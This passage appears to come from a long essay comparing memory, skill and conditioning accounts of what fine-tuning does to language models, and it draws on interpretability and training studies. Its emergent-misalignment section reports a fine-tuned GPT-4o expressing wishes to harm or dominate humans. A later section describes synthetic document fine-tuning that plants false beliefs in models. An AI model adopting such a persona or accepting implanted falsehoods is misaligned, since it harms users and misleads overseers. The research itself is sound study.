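Nanda and colleagues found that the network developed the procedure gradually, although the jump in accuracy makes it look sudden. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it built the trigonometric procedure, and its answers on the training pairs came to depend on it. Test accuracy stayed low because, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, the memorised solution was still adding noise to the output. Over the next 4,600 passes, weight decay, a common addition to training that keeps shrinking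 the weights, removed the memorised solution, and accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply. Weight decay favoured the procedure because it solved the task with smaller weights.

Without weight decay or some similar pressure, these networks never grokked. The network has about 227,000 weights. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, it could store the whole table about nine times over, so lack of space can't explain why it stopped memorising.

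It's hard to know how far this example generalises. The analysis took a lot of manual work and covers a small network trained on one task. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found grokking when networks added as many as five numbers, but noted that it is still difficult to fully understand how large language models do modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some other modular operations have no neat formula to look for in the weights. The experiment therefore shows that training can replace a memorised table with a procedure, but not that it usually does so in a language model.

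### Which documents teach a model to reason

Taking a large model apart in this way isn't practical, but researchers can ask which training documents its answers depend on. If the model retrieves an answer, that answer should depend on the few documents that contain it. If the model uses a procedure, the answer should depend on documents that demonstrate the procedure, and the same documents should help with many different questions.

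Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with influence functions. The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes, which would cost far too much to do for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result from the trained model:

influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

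Here θ stands for the weights, f is the log-probability the model gives to its answer, and L(x, θ) is its loss on document x. The gradient ∇ measures how a quantity changes with each weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss and accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

They used two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and scored 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 that required simple mathematics. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points.

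For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, it appeared there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. A lack of answers in the sample doesn't explain this, because a search of part of the sample found steps of the answer for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500.

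The influential documents for the mathematical questions tended to demonstrate methods. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. This correlation was mostly absent for factual questions and for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning.

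These results favour the skill account, but the 5 million documents were only a small sample of the training data, so the models could have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant, and because a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. In the larger model, however, influence was somewhat more concentrated in the top documents for mathematics than for facts, the opposite of what one would expect if only facts depended on a few sources. The researchers suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, though they say the result may be noise.

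*DATE-LM* (2025) tested methods that trace a model's answers to its training data by comparing them with ordinary text search. Earlier comparisons had often favoured search because the question and the supporting document shared words. When the researchers removed that overlap, the tracing methods did better.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, are more cautious. They trained one model on a corpus and another on the same corpus with every sentence that had a given property, such as a grammatical construction, removed. This let them check whether influence functions gave high scores to the sentences that had taught the property. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always have the property. The models were far smaller than Command R, so the result doesn't overturn the earlier study. But it means a high score for a page of slope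 calculations doesn't prove that the model learned slopes from that page.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) provides evidence that doesn't rely on influence scores. The researchers trained models briefly on abstract, structured data before any ordinary text, and the models then learned language, code and mathematics better. The abstract data contained no facts about the world, so the models probably gained some general ability to manipulate symbols, although the early training may just have given the weights a better starting point.

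### Moving a skill from one model to another

If fine-tuning stores a skill in the weights, it should be possible to find the weights that changed and transfer the skill with them. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) did this with RoBERTa-base, a small language model that they fine-tuned on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then built a grafted model, which takes a few weights from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the original:

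θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre

The mask γ is 1 for each weight to transfer and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The researchers chose the mask by starting with the weights that had changed most in fine-tuning and adjusting the selection to reduce the loss on the task. Transferring fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the total, recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. On film reviews, the grafted model was 92.4% accurate, compared with 92.3% for the fully fine-tuned one.

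The 95% is a share of total accuracy, including what a model would get by guessing. On QNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%. Guessing gives 50%, so the graft kept about 91% of the improvement over chance, which is still a lot for so few weights.

When the researchers fine-tuned one model on eight datasets together, the masks for different tasks hardly overlapped, though similar tasks shared slightly more weights. Grafting the weights for one task helped with that task and similar ones, but not with the others. One would expect this if skills were somewhat separate parts of the model.

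However, the result depends on how the model was trained. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned models on a single task with AdamW, a standard training algorithm for transformers, they found no small set of weights that worked unless they also penalised changes to the weights. The mask is also fitted to the task, as a probe is, so some of the performance may come from the selection itself. Even a perfect graft wouldn't show that 8,500 weights contain everything needed to judge a review. They rely on a hundred million others that already process English, so they may only switch on an existing ability. The same doubt applies to skills that seem to come from reinforcement learning.

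Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used the whole change in the weights instead of a small part of it. They call this change a task vector:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Adding τ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model. But one can also subtract it, or add the vectors of two tasks A and B:

θ_new = θ_pre − λτ

θ_new = θ_pre + λ(τ_A + τ_B)

where the researchers chose the scaling factor λ using held-out data. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. Then they subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, whose rate had been 4.8%, and the rate fell to 0.8%. The model predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as before. Subtracting the vector therefore suppressed toxic writing in general, including sentences that were not in the training comments. A random change of the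 same size had no such effect.

Adding vectors worked well too. The researchers fine-tuned an image model separately on eight classification tasks. A single model with two of the vectors added was on average 98.9% as accurate as the two specialised models. With all eight vectors added, their best model was 91.2% as accurate as the specialised models.

Later work has found limits to treating skills as modules that can be added and removed. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested the simplest explanation of why this works, that the effects of small weight changes just add up. Models simplified to behave that way were significantly less accurate after addition, so interactions between weights also contribute. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives mathematical guarantees, but only for simple two-way classification tasks. In that setting, addition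 works when the tasks are unrelated or aligned, and subtraction works when they are unrelated or contradictory. According to a survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), addition depends on the vectors being nearly at right angles, and combining them can produce behaviour that simple addition would not predict. Two skills that use the same parts of a model may therefore be impossible to separate by adding or subtracting vectors.

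### Is it only a patchwork of memorised cases?

A critic can accept most of this and still doubt that language models have skills. A model trained on millions of worked sums could answer a new one by combining pieces of sums it remembers. It would seem skilled on ordinary questions but fail on unusual ones.

Researchers test for this by changing a problem the model can already solve. In 2024, for instance, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules, such as addition in base nine, where 34 + 45 is 80 instead of 79. The models did much worse than on the usual versions but still got some of the changed problems right. Ruis and colleagues cite this study and several others from 2022 to 2024, noting that they all found that how well a model reasons depends on how often similar problems appeared in its training data. The models in those studies are now old, so their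 failures don't show the limits of current models.

Defenders of the skill account can reply that changing the rules is an unfair test. The modular addition network contains a procedure, which researchers have read from its weights, yet it would fail at addition modulo 100 because its sines and cosines are built around 113. A procedure can be narrow, so a model that fails in base nine may still have learned one for carrying at ten. Changing the numbers while keeping the rules is a better test, and the network passes it on thousands of unseen pairs. The effect of frequency doesn't settle the matter either, because a model would also learn a procedure better with more examples of it.

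Researchers can also test for a patchwork by changing the training data instead of the problem. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus. Models trained on the remaining text could still handle the construction, apparently because they had learned from related phrases. But when Oba and colleagues taught models invented words, the models learned only from sentences that showed the relevant usage directly, not from indirect evidence. Some of the successes may therefore come from short, familiar word combinations that the filtering missed.

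The patchwork objection is strongest for problems common in the training data, where a memorised answer and a calculated one look the same. Ruis and colleagues accept that models sometimes retrieve answers to reasoning questions, and claim only that a more general strategy is possible. A large model may well do both, as the small network did midway through training, when it had both a working procedure and a memorised table.

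### What the skill account predicts for the novelist

On the skill account, the manner of the novelist with eight published books and an unpublished ninth is a procedure. Given a subject and a situation, it produces the choices she tends to make, such as where to end a sentence or how much to leave unsaid. She may follow its rules without being able to state them, which is the kind of knowledge Ryle had in mind.

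This view gives the most reason to expect success on the new scene. The fine-tuned model should be able to write in her manner about subjects she has never written about, without borrowing her sentences, and the imitation should still work as the subject moves away from her books. In the invented figures used earlier, a skill could explain the 0.4 drop in loss on the unseen page, but not the further 1.5 drop on the published passage.

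The account predicts that the model will do much worse with the passage and the plot fact. A procedure for writing like her would produce a convincing page, but not the one she wrote. If asked about a neighbour who appears once, the model might give a name that suits the book but is wrong.

The methods in this section suggest two further tests of whether her manner is a procedure. If it is, the training passages that most influence one new scene should also influence scenes on other subjects, as the slope documents did for different slope questions. Subtracting her task vector should also make the model write less like her without making it less fluent. The closest precedent for the second test is the toxicity experiment, but toxicity is much cruder than one novelist's style, and many people write toxic comments. Her style is also harder to score than a sum, because there is no single correct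 way to write a scene. Even if both tests succeeded, the model might have learned the procedure in pretraining from novelists like her.

A model that has learned a procedure can handle an unsigned page from the ninth book more easily than one that has only stored copies. But naming the author from her prose is the reverse of writing like her, and training a model to do one needn't teach it to do the other. The skill account also depends partly on memory, because a model can't work out her name from her sentences alone and must have stored the link between her style and her name.

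## The view that training stores a conditioning on sources already learned

A fine-tuned model may write like a novelist because it could already write like her before fine-tuning. The conditioning account starts from the fact that pretraining text comes from a huge number of people, and a model predicts the text better if it can tell the writers apart.

If fine-tuning only selects one of these writers, it has very little to store. Thirty bits are enough to pick one writer out of a billion, whereas reconstructing the works of the prolific author considered earlier would take about 5.4 million bits. However, this kind of fine-tuning can only select a writer the model has already learned.

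### A mixture of sources

The account treats a pretrained model as a mixture:

p(x) = Σₐ p(a) p(x | a)

The sum runs over all sources a. Each source has a share p(a), and p(x | a) is the probability that source a would produce the text x. A source can be a person, a newspaper, a genre or a fictional character.

A prompt changes the shares by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each share by the probability that the source would have written the prompt and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the prompt gives a final score and the names of two teams, sports reporters gain and poets lose. Fine-tuning on documents d₁, …, dₙ would make the same kind of change permanent:

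p_new(a) = p(a) p(d₁ | a) … p(dₙ | a) / Σ_b p(b) p(d₁ | b) … p(dₙ | b)

In the strict version of the account nothing else changes, so every source goes on writing exactly as it did after pretraining.

Suppose a source has a share of 0.001, and each of three documents favours it by 3 nats over the rest of the mixture. A nat is a unit of log-probability based on the natural logarithm, so each document is e³ ≈ 20 times more probable under this source than under the others. The odds start at 1 to 999, and three documents multiply them by e⁹ ≈ 8,103:

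| Documents | Odds for the source | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 to 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.02 to 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 8.1 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 163 to 1 | 0.99 |

Three nats is a small advantage. Over a document of 1,000 tokens it comes to 0.003 nats per token, which makes each token about 0.3% more probable on average. A reader wouldn't notice that in a sentence, but it adds up over a page. If models work like this, it would help explain why a small dataset can change their behaviour a great deal.

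### From simulators to personas

The 2022 essay "Simulators", by the pseudonymous AI researcher janus, compares GPT-3 and similar models to the laws of physics. It compares the writers and characters in their output, or simulacra, to objects that move according to those laws. The laws have no goals, although some of the things that obey them do. The blog Astral Codex Ten retells one of janus's examples, in which a user asked GPT a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. Any text that might follow the question was a suitable continuation of the first prompt, while the second called for text with a clever speaker in it.

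In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) made the narrower claim that a model predicting text sometimes forms a partial representation of the beliefs and aims of whoever wrote it, and that this representation affects what the model writes next. He tested this with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, even where the two contradicted each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with ten statements by a single author, and trained a small network on them without identifying the authors.

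The network's own articles were about as consistent as the originals: 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author, and 36% only an author who believed everything. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A statements 89% of the time. The type of author could therefore be both read from the network's internal state and changed by altering that state, although the training data had no labels for it. However, Andreas designed the data as a mixture of author types, so a network that fitted them well would almost inevitably behave like such a mixture, and real text may not divide so neatly.

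Andreas found a similar case in a 2017 experiment on real text. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and setting its value made the network write praise or complaints.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that a good enough model has to represent more than authors, because what people write depends on what happens around them. It treats a prompt as an observation, and the model's continuation as reflecting whatever state of the world would best explain that observation. If a text says that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might continue as if he had gone home to his family. A model that has learned he grew up in the Bay Area might give a higher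 probability to an earthquake as the reason. A "source" in the formula should therefore mean a writer in particular circumstances. The paper also counts fine-tuning as a way to condition a model.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, give the most developed version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*, which applies it to AI assistants. They call the characters a model can simulate personas, and they regard the assistant that users talk to as one of them. Under the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a distribution over personas, and later training updates that distribution, with each training example as evidence. To predict the effect of training a model to give answer y to question x, one asks what sort of character would say y in reply to x.

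They qualify this by saying that later training can add abilities, such as the syntax Anthropic's models use to call software tools, which no persona from pretraining could have known, and that it leaves a distribution over personas instead of a single fixed character. They discuss the strict claim separately as "fine-tuning = conditioning" and consider it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

### Reinforcement learning as an update

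This account may also cover reinforcement learning, which looks like a poor fit because it rewards the model's own attempts instead of showing it documents. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that reinforcement learning in its usual form also amounts to a Bayesian update.

If reward is all that counts, the best a model can do is produce the highest-scoring text every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they cite studies in which it showed up as less fluent and less varied output. To prevent it, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀:

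J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the new model's distribution over texts, r(x) is the reward for text x, and β sets the size of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over texts that the new model writes. The distribution that maximises J is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* gives

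J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best choice.

For example, suppose 1% of a model's answers are polite, and polite answers get a reward of 1 while all others get 0. With β = 0.2, the formula multiplies the probability of every polite answer by e⁵ ≈ 148 before rescaling, and polite answers rise to 60%. With β = 0.1, they rise to 99.6%. In both cases the polite answers keep their relative probabilities, so they are as varied as before.

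Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference because the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior, exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. They make this interpretation literal by requiring rewards to be zero or negative, so that exp(r(x)) can be the probability that a text is, for example, inoffensive. The optimum is then the original model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

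This helps the conditioning account less than it first appears to, because the formula reweights texts and the account is about sources. Putting the mixture in place of π₀ makes the difference visible:

p_new(a) ∝ p(a) × (average of exp(r(x)/β) over texts by a)

p_new(x | a) ∝ p(x | a) exp(r(x)/β)

Rewarding a model for brevity gives terse writers more weight, but it also makes talkative writers terser. The strict account allows only the first change.

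The result also describes the best possible distribution, which training may not reach. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent π*, and that their theory doesn't yet explain some regularities seen in practice, such as how reward grows as a model moves away from the original. Hubinger and colleagues think it is plausible but uncertain that reinforcement learning from human feedback produces a predictive model conditioned in some way. They worry that training for helpfulness might first select a helpful character, then discard everything except its machinery for pursuing goals.

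### A thousand examples

Early support for the account came from a 2023 study in which Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. They called the result LIMA. In 43% of comparisons, human judges thought its answer was at least as good as GPT-4's. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that the training that turns it into an assistant mostly teaches it which format and style to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

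Judges who compare answers respond to style as well as substance, so the study could not separate the two. In 2024 Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues separated them by fine-tuning models on increasing numbers of examples. The models learned the style of an answer from a handful of examples, but their scores on mathematics and other reasoning tasks kept improving as the number grew, roughly following a power law. The essay on the persona selection model cites mixed results from 2025. Guo and colleagues found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in pretraining data, while Donoway and colleagues found that small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. The hypothesis has held up better for style, which is what matters for imitating an author, than for ability.

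### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the security holes. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Some expressed a wish to harm or dominate humans. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

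On the skill account, this training should only produce a model that writes bad code. Marks and colleagues explain the model's misaligned answers to other questions by considering what kind of person would hand over such code without mentioning its flaws, such as someone malicious, a saboteur or someone deeply sarcastic. Training makes the model more likely to write as one of these characters, including when it answers other questions. One of the comparisons Betley and colleagues made supports this reading. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, training on much the same code produced hardly any misalignment.

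In a related experiment that involved no malicious character, the same group fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance putting the number of American states at 38. Old bird names have no bearing on the number of states, but the people who used them lived when there were fewer.

Other groups have found emergent misalignment with different data and models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work that produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. A single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough. Such an adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to a layer's output, so it has little capacity to store a new character, but it may be enough to push the model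 towards one it has already learned.

If fine-tuning selects from what a model has already learned, the model's state beforehand should help predict the outcome. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning and found that they could use these activations to predict how aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. This fits the account, but it could also happen without personas, because some questions may leave more room for a bad answer.

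### Looking for the personas

Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues examined fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o with a method that splits activations into separate features. One feature became more active in the misaligned models, and steering with it strengthened or suppressed the misalignment. In pretraining documents, the same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

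Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a general way to find such directions. They gave a model pairs of instructions, one asking it to show a trait such as sycophancy and the other asking it to avoid the trait. They subtracted the model's average activations under the second instruction from those under the first and called the difference a persona vector. They then fine-tuned models on various datasets and measured how far each had moved along the vector. This distance correlated with how strongly the model showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. Adding the vector to the activations during fine-tuning reduced how much training had to instill the trait, and the finished model showed less of it.

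This is probably the most direct evidence for the account, because it links the effects of a prompt and of fine-tuning to the same direction in the network. But a correlation along one direction reveals little about what else fine-tuning changed. Marks and colleagues also caution that features a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it acquires later, in which case the methods would mostly find evidence that favors the account.

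Inoculation prompting tests the idea by changing the training prompts and keeping the answers. In 2025, Tan et al. and Wichers et al. found that if the training prompts explicitly ask for an unwanted behaviour, the model shows much less of it later, when prompts no longer ask for it. Marks et al. compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. In one of Tan et al.'s experiments, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. When the training prompts included a statement that the model always spoke Spanish, it learned to write in capitals but still answered in English.

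The conditioning account explains this well, since Spanish produced on instruction is not evidence about who is speaking. But Tan and colleagues favour something like a simpler explanation. The instruction makes Spanish words probable before any training, so the loss on them is already low and training changes the weights little. This explanation predicts the same result without referring to characters.

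### What a mixture cannot do

Bayes' rule can't raise a share from zero. If nobody in the pretraining data wrote in a certain way, reweighting won't produce a writer who does.

Defenders can reply that sources needn't be whole people. Chen and colleagues found that their "evil" vector broke down into smaller features, including insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. If a model represents a writer as a combination of such features, training can select a combination that no real writer had. Twenty features with two settings each allow more than a million combinations. The reply works, but turning an unfamiliar combination of features into good prose is very close to what the previous section called a skill.

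Some of what later training adds isn't even assembled from parts learned in pretraining. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that a few features, less than 1% of the total in their study, exist only in models trained as assistants. An experiment in the essay on the persona selection model is harder to explain as pure selection. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a text in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the assistant will work out a probability with two dice, and if it lands tails, the assistant will help poison a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the result, while the user is still speaking. A good predictor of coin flips should give heads and tails equal chances, and over 50 versions of the text the pretrained model came close to that. The assistant model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Defenders can say that the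 assistant's traits have spread to everything the model writes, but that would mean training has changed p(x | a) for sources other than the assistant, which the strict version rules out.

Gradient descent also isn't Bayesian updating. Suppose a network did store the shares as adjustable numbers, with p(a) proportional to exp(wₐ). One step of training on a document x with step size η would change them by

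Δwₐ = η (p(a | x) − p(a))

In the worked example, the first document raises the source's share from 0.001 to 0.02 under Bayes' rule, which means raising wₐ by about 3 relative to the rest. With η = 1, a step of gradient descent raises it by only about 0.02, so rare sources gain much more slowly than they would under Bayes' rule. On the other hand, training usually goes through the same documents several times and counts the same evidence on each pass, while Bayes' rule counts it only once. The direction of the change is still right, because a source gains from a step exactly when the document is more probable under that source than under the mixture as a whole. A defender of the view can therefore use Bayes' rule to predict the direction in which training changes a model, but not the size of the change.

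A real network has no separate parameter for each source. A training step that makes the network favour one writer also changes how it writes in general, and long training may alter a character more than it selects one. A reader commenting on the persona selection model cites such an account in the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, where reinforcement learning on long tasks gradually distorts the assistant's character until little of the original is left.

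The most serious worry is that the account can explain any result. If training on insecure code had made GPT-4o timid, someone could have said that careless programmers tend to lack confidence. The mathematics of the penalty also fits any result. Language models give every possible text a nonzero probability, so for any fine-tuned model π one can define a reward r(x) = β ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) and present the model as an update of the original, even if it has learned an entirely new language.

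The view rules nothing out unless its defenders say in advance what the sources are, or at least which examples should point to the same kind of writer. Marks and colleagues' rule of asking who would say such a thing partly does this, and it predicts that changing the prompt can reverse the effect of training on the same answers. The rule helps little with subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait.

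The strict version makes a much riskier prediction. In a mixture, p(x) is at least p(a) p(x | a), which means that

−ln p(x) ≤ −ln p(x | a) − ln p(a)

Knowing the source in advance can therefore reduce the total log loss on a text of any length by at most −ln p(a) nats. For a share of 0.001 the limit is 6.9 nats, and for one writer in a billion it is about 21. The reduction is small because the original mixture already shifts towards the right source as the text goes on, so fine-tuning only removes the uncertainty at the start. Any larger reduction must come from a change in the sources themselves.

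### What the conditioning account predicts for the novelist

For the novelist with eight published books and an unpublished ninth, this view predicts that a model needs little training to write a new scene in her style. Training on a few chapters might work nearly as well as training on all eight books, and putting those chapters in the original model's prompt might work nearly as well as fine-tuning. The imitation should be best if pretraining included her work or that of similar writers. If she writes like nobody else, the scene should shift towards the style of the most similar kind of novelist in the pretraining data.

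The fine-tuned model should take on her other traits as well as her style. If she wrote in the 1950s, it may answer unrelated questions with that decade's opinions and general knowledge, as the model trained on old bird names did with those of the 19th century. It might even claim to be her. Neither of the other accounts gives much reason to expect this from training on scenes alone.

The invented loss figures from earlier count against the strict version. Fine-tuning lowered the loss on a page of the ninth book by 0.4 nats per token, or 160 nats if the page has 400 tokens. Selecting one writer in a billion could lower it by at most 21 nats. Under the strict version, the reduction should also come mostly in the opening lines and shrink as the author becomes clear from the text. But real models may be bad at working out an author from a page, so a fairer comparison would give the original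 model several of her chapters to read first. If its loss then fell to the fine-tuned model's level, selection would be enough to explain the difference. If a gap remained, fine-tuning would probably have taught the model something about her prose.

Reciting a passage and recalling a plot fact depend on what pretraining stored. Selecting the novelist makes her published sentences more probable, which could bring out text from pretraining, as fine-tuning did in Liu and colleagues' study. But reweighting can't supply a book that was absent from the pretraining data. If a model fine-tuned on a novel written after its pretraining ended then recited a chapter of it, the strict version would be wrong.

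This account explains more easily than the other two how a model could name the author of an unsigned page, because a mixture has to estimate p(a | x) to predict the next word. Andreas's network did this for its three types of author without labels. A model would still need a stored link from the novelist's prose to her name. Fine-tuning on her books also raises her share of the mixture, so she starts every page with a higher probability. This would explain why a model might name her for pages by other novelists.

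## Does fine-tuning add something new or select what is already there?

The memory, skill and conditioning accounts can all explain a model that recites a novel or writes like its author. They disagree more sharply about what happens when someone trains a finished model further. In their purest forms, they predict roughly this:

| | Memory | Skill | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much data does a change need? | Enough to repeat each item the model should keep | Enough varied examples to show the procedure | Little, if it clearly points to one source |
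| Can the model learn new facts? | Yes, while it has room | Not from a procedure alone | No, only facts that some source already knew |
| How far does a change spread? | Hardly beyond the training texts | To new cases of the same task | To everything the source would do differently |
| Could a prompt do the same? | Only by supplying the text | Only if the model can already do the task | Yes, for the most part |

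Hardly anyone defends a whole column, but the predictions are specific enough to test.

### Teaching a model facts it didn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether a model can learn new facts. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions, such as where a place called Benedict is (Hubbard County). To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question 170 times, with different sample questions in the prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right, and 36% of the facts were unknown.

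They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it had learned all the facts.

By then it had also got worse at facts it knew before. When every training fact was unknown, test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the peak to 25.8% after 50 passes. On the facts that the original model had known best, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results:

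test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If the model learns unknown facts that make up another tenth of the set, its test accuracy falls by about 0.8 percentage points. The same pattern appeared on kinds of question that were absent from the training set, so learning where a place is could make the model more likely to get the founder of a company wrong.

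If each fact were a separate record, adding one wouldn't damage the others. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. When they replaced the answers it didn't know in the training data with "I don't know", the model declined many test questions, but its accuracy on those it answered was 61.8% both at its peak and after 50 passes through the data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence for another explanation, that the words of a newly learned answer become more probable even where they are irrelevant. Both explanations could be true.

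The study used one model and one-line answers. It also can't prove that the unknown facts were new to the model, because a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it in all 170 attempts.

Researchers have since taught models facts by training them on many different texts about each one. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model generates thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true. The target model then trains on them as if they were more pretraining text. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), the writing model first generates document types, then ideas for each type, then full documents, which it criticises and revises. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used false claims about baking cakes, Roman concrete and a Kansas vote on abortion, with 40,000 documents of about 500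 tokens for each topic. That is 20 million tokens per topic, or about 190 novels the length of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, so changing what a model treats as true can require far more text than the claim itself contains.

A prompt can state the same claim in a sentence, but the effect seems weaker. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained 25 models on 10,000 documents each, with one false fact per model. It also trained a model to accept whatever facts its prompt listed. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the model still gave way when a user argued with it over several turns. The beliefs from document training held up better.

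The conditioning account can explain this difference, because ten thousand documents are much more evidence than one prompt and should take more argument to outweigh. But the strict version of the account requires that some source in the pretraining data already expressed the belief. That's plausible for a bad baking tip, but not for the result of an election held after pretraining ended.

### A wrapper over old abilities

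Fine-tuning can also seem to remove an ability. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens to the old ability inside small transformers. In one experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning sets, every string had one more b than a, so the model could answer correctly by counting a and adding one.

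When b had been rare in pretraining, the model relied on this shortcut. It seemed to have lost the ability to count a, but a linear probe could still recover the number of a's from its activations. After a gentle fine-tuning run, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper because it changes how the model uses an old ability without removing it.

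They also worked with models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing stories with a twist, then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they trained a model that had never seen such stories in pretraining. One of the fine-tuned models and the comparison model both started with twists in 12% of their stories:

| Training steps on stories with twists | Model that had learned twists in pretraining | Model that had not |
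|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The first model's early lead suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed the ability without deleting it. Fine-tuning can also reportedly restore a model's verbatim recall of its pretraining text, which supports the same interpretation.

The letter-counting task made a wrapper likely, because the old ability was almost enough to solve the new task. Fine-tuning did change how the model worked when the learning rate was higher and the data contained no shortcut. Even a wrapper is only partly selection, since the model had to learn to add one to the count.

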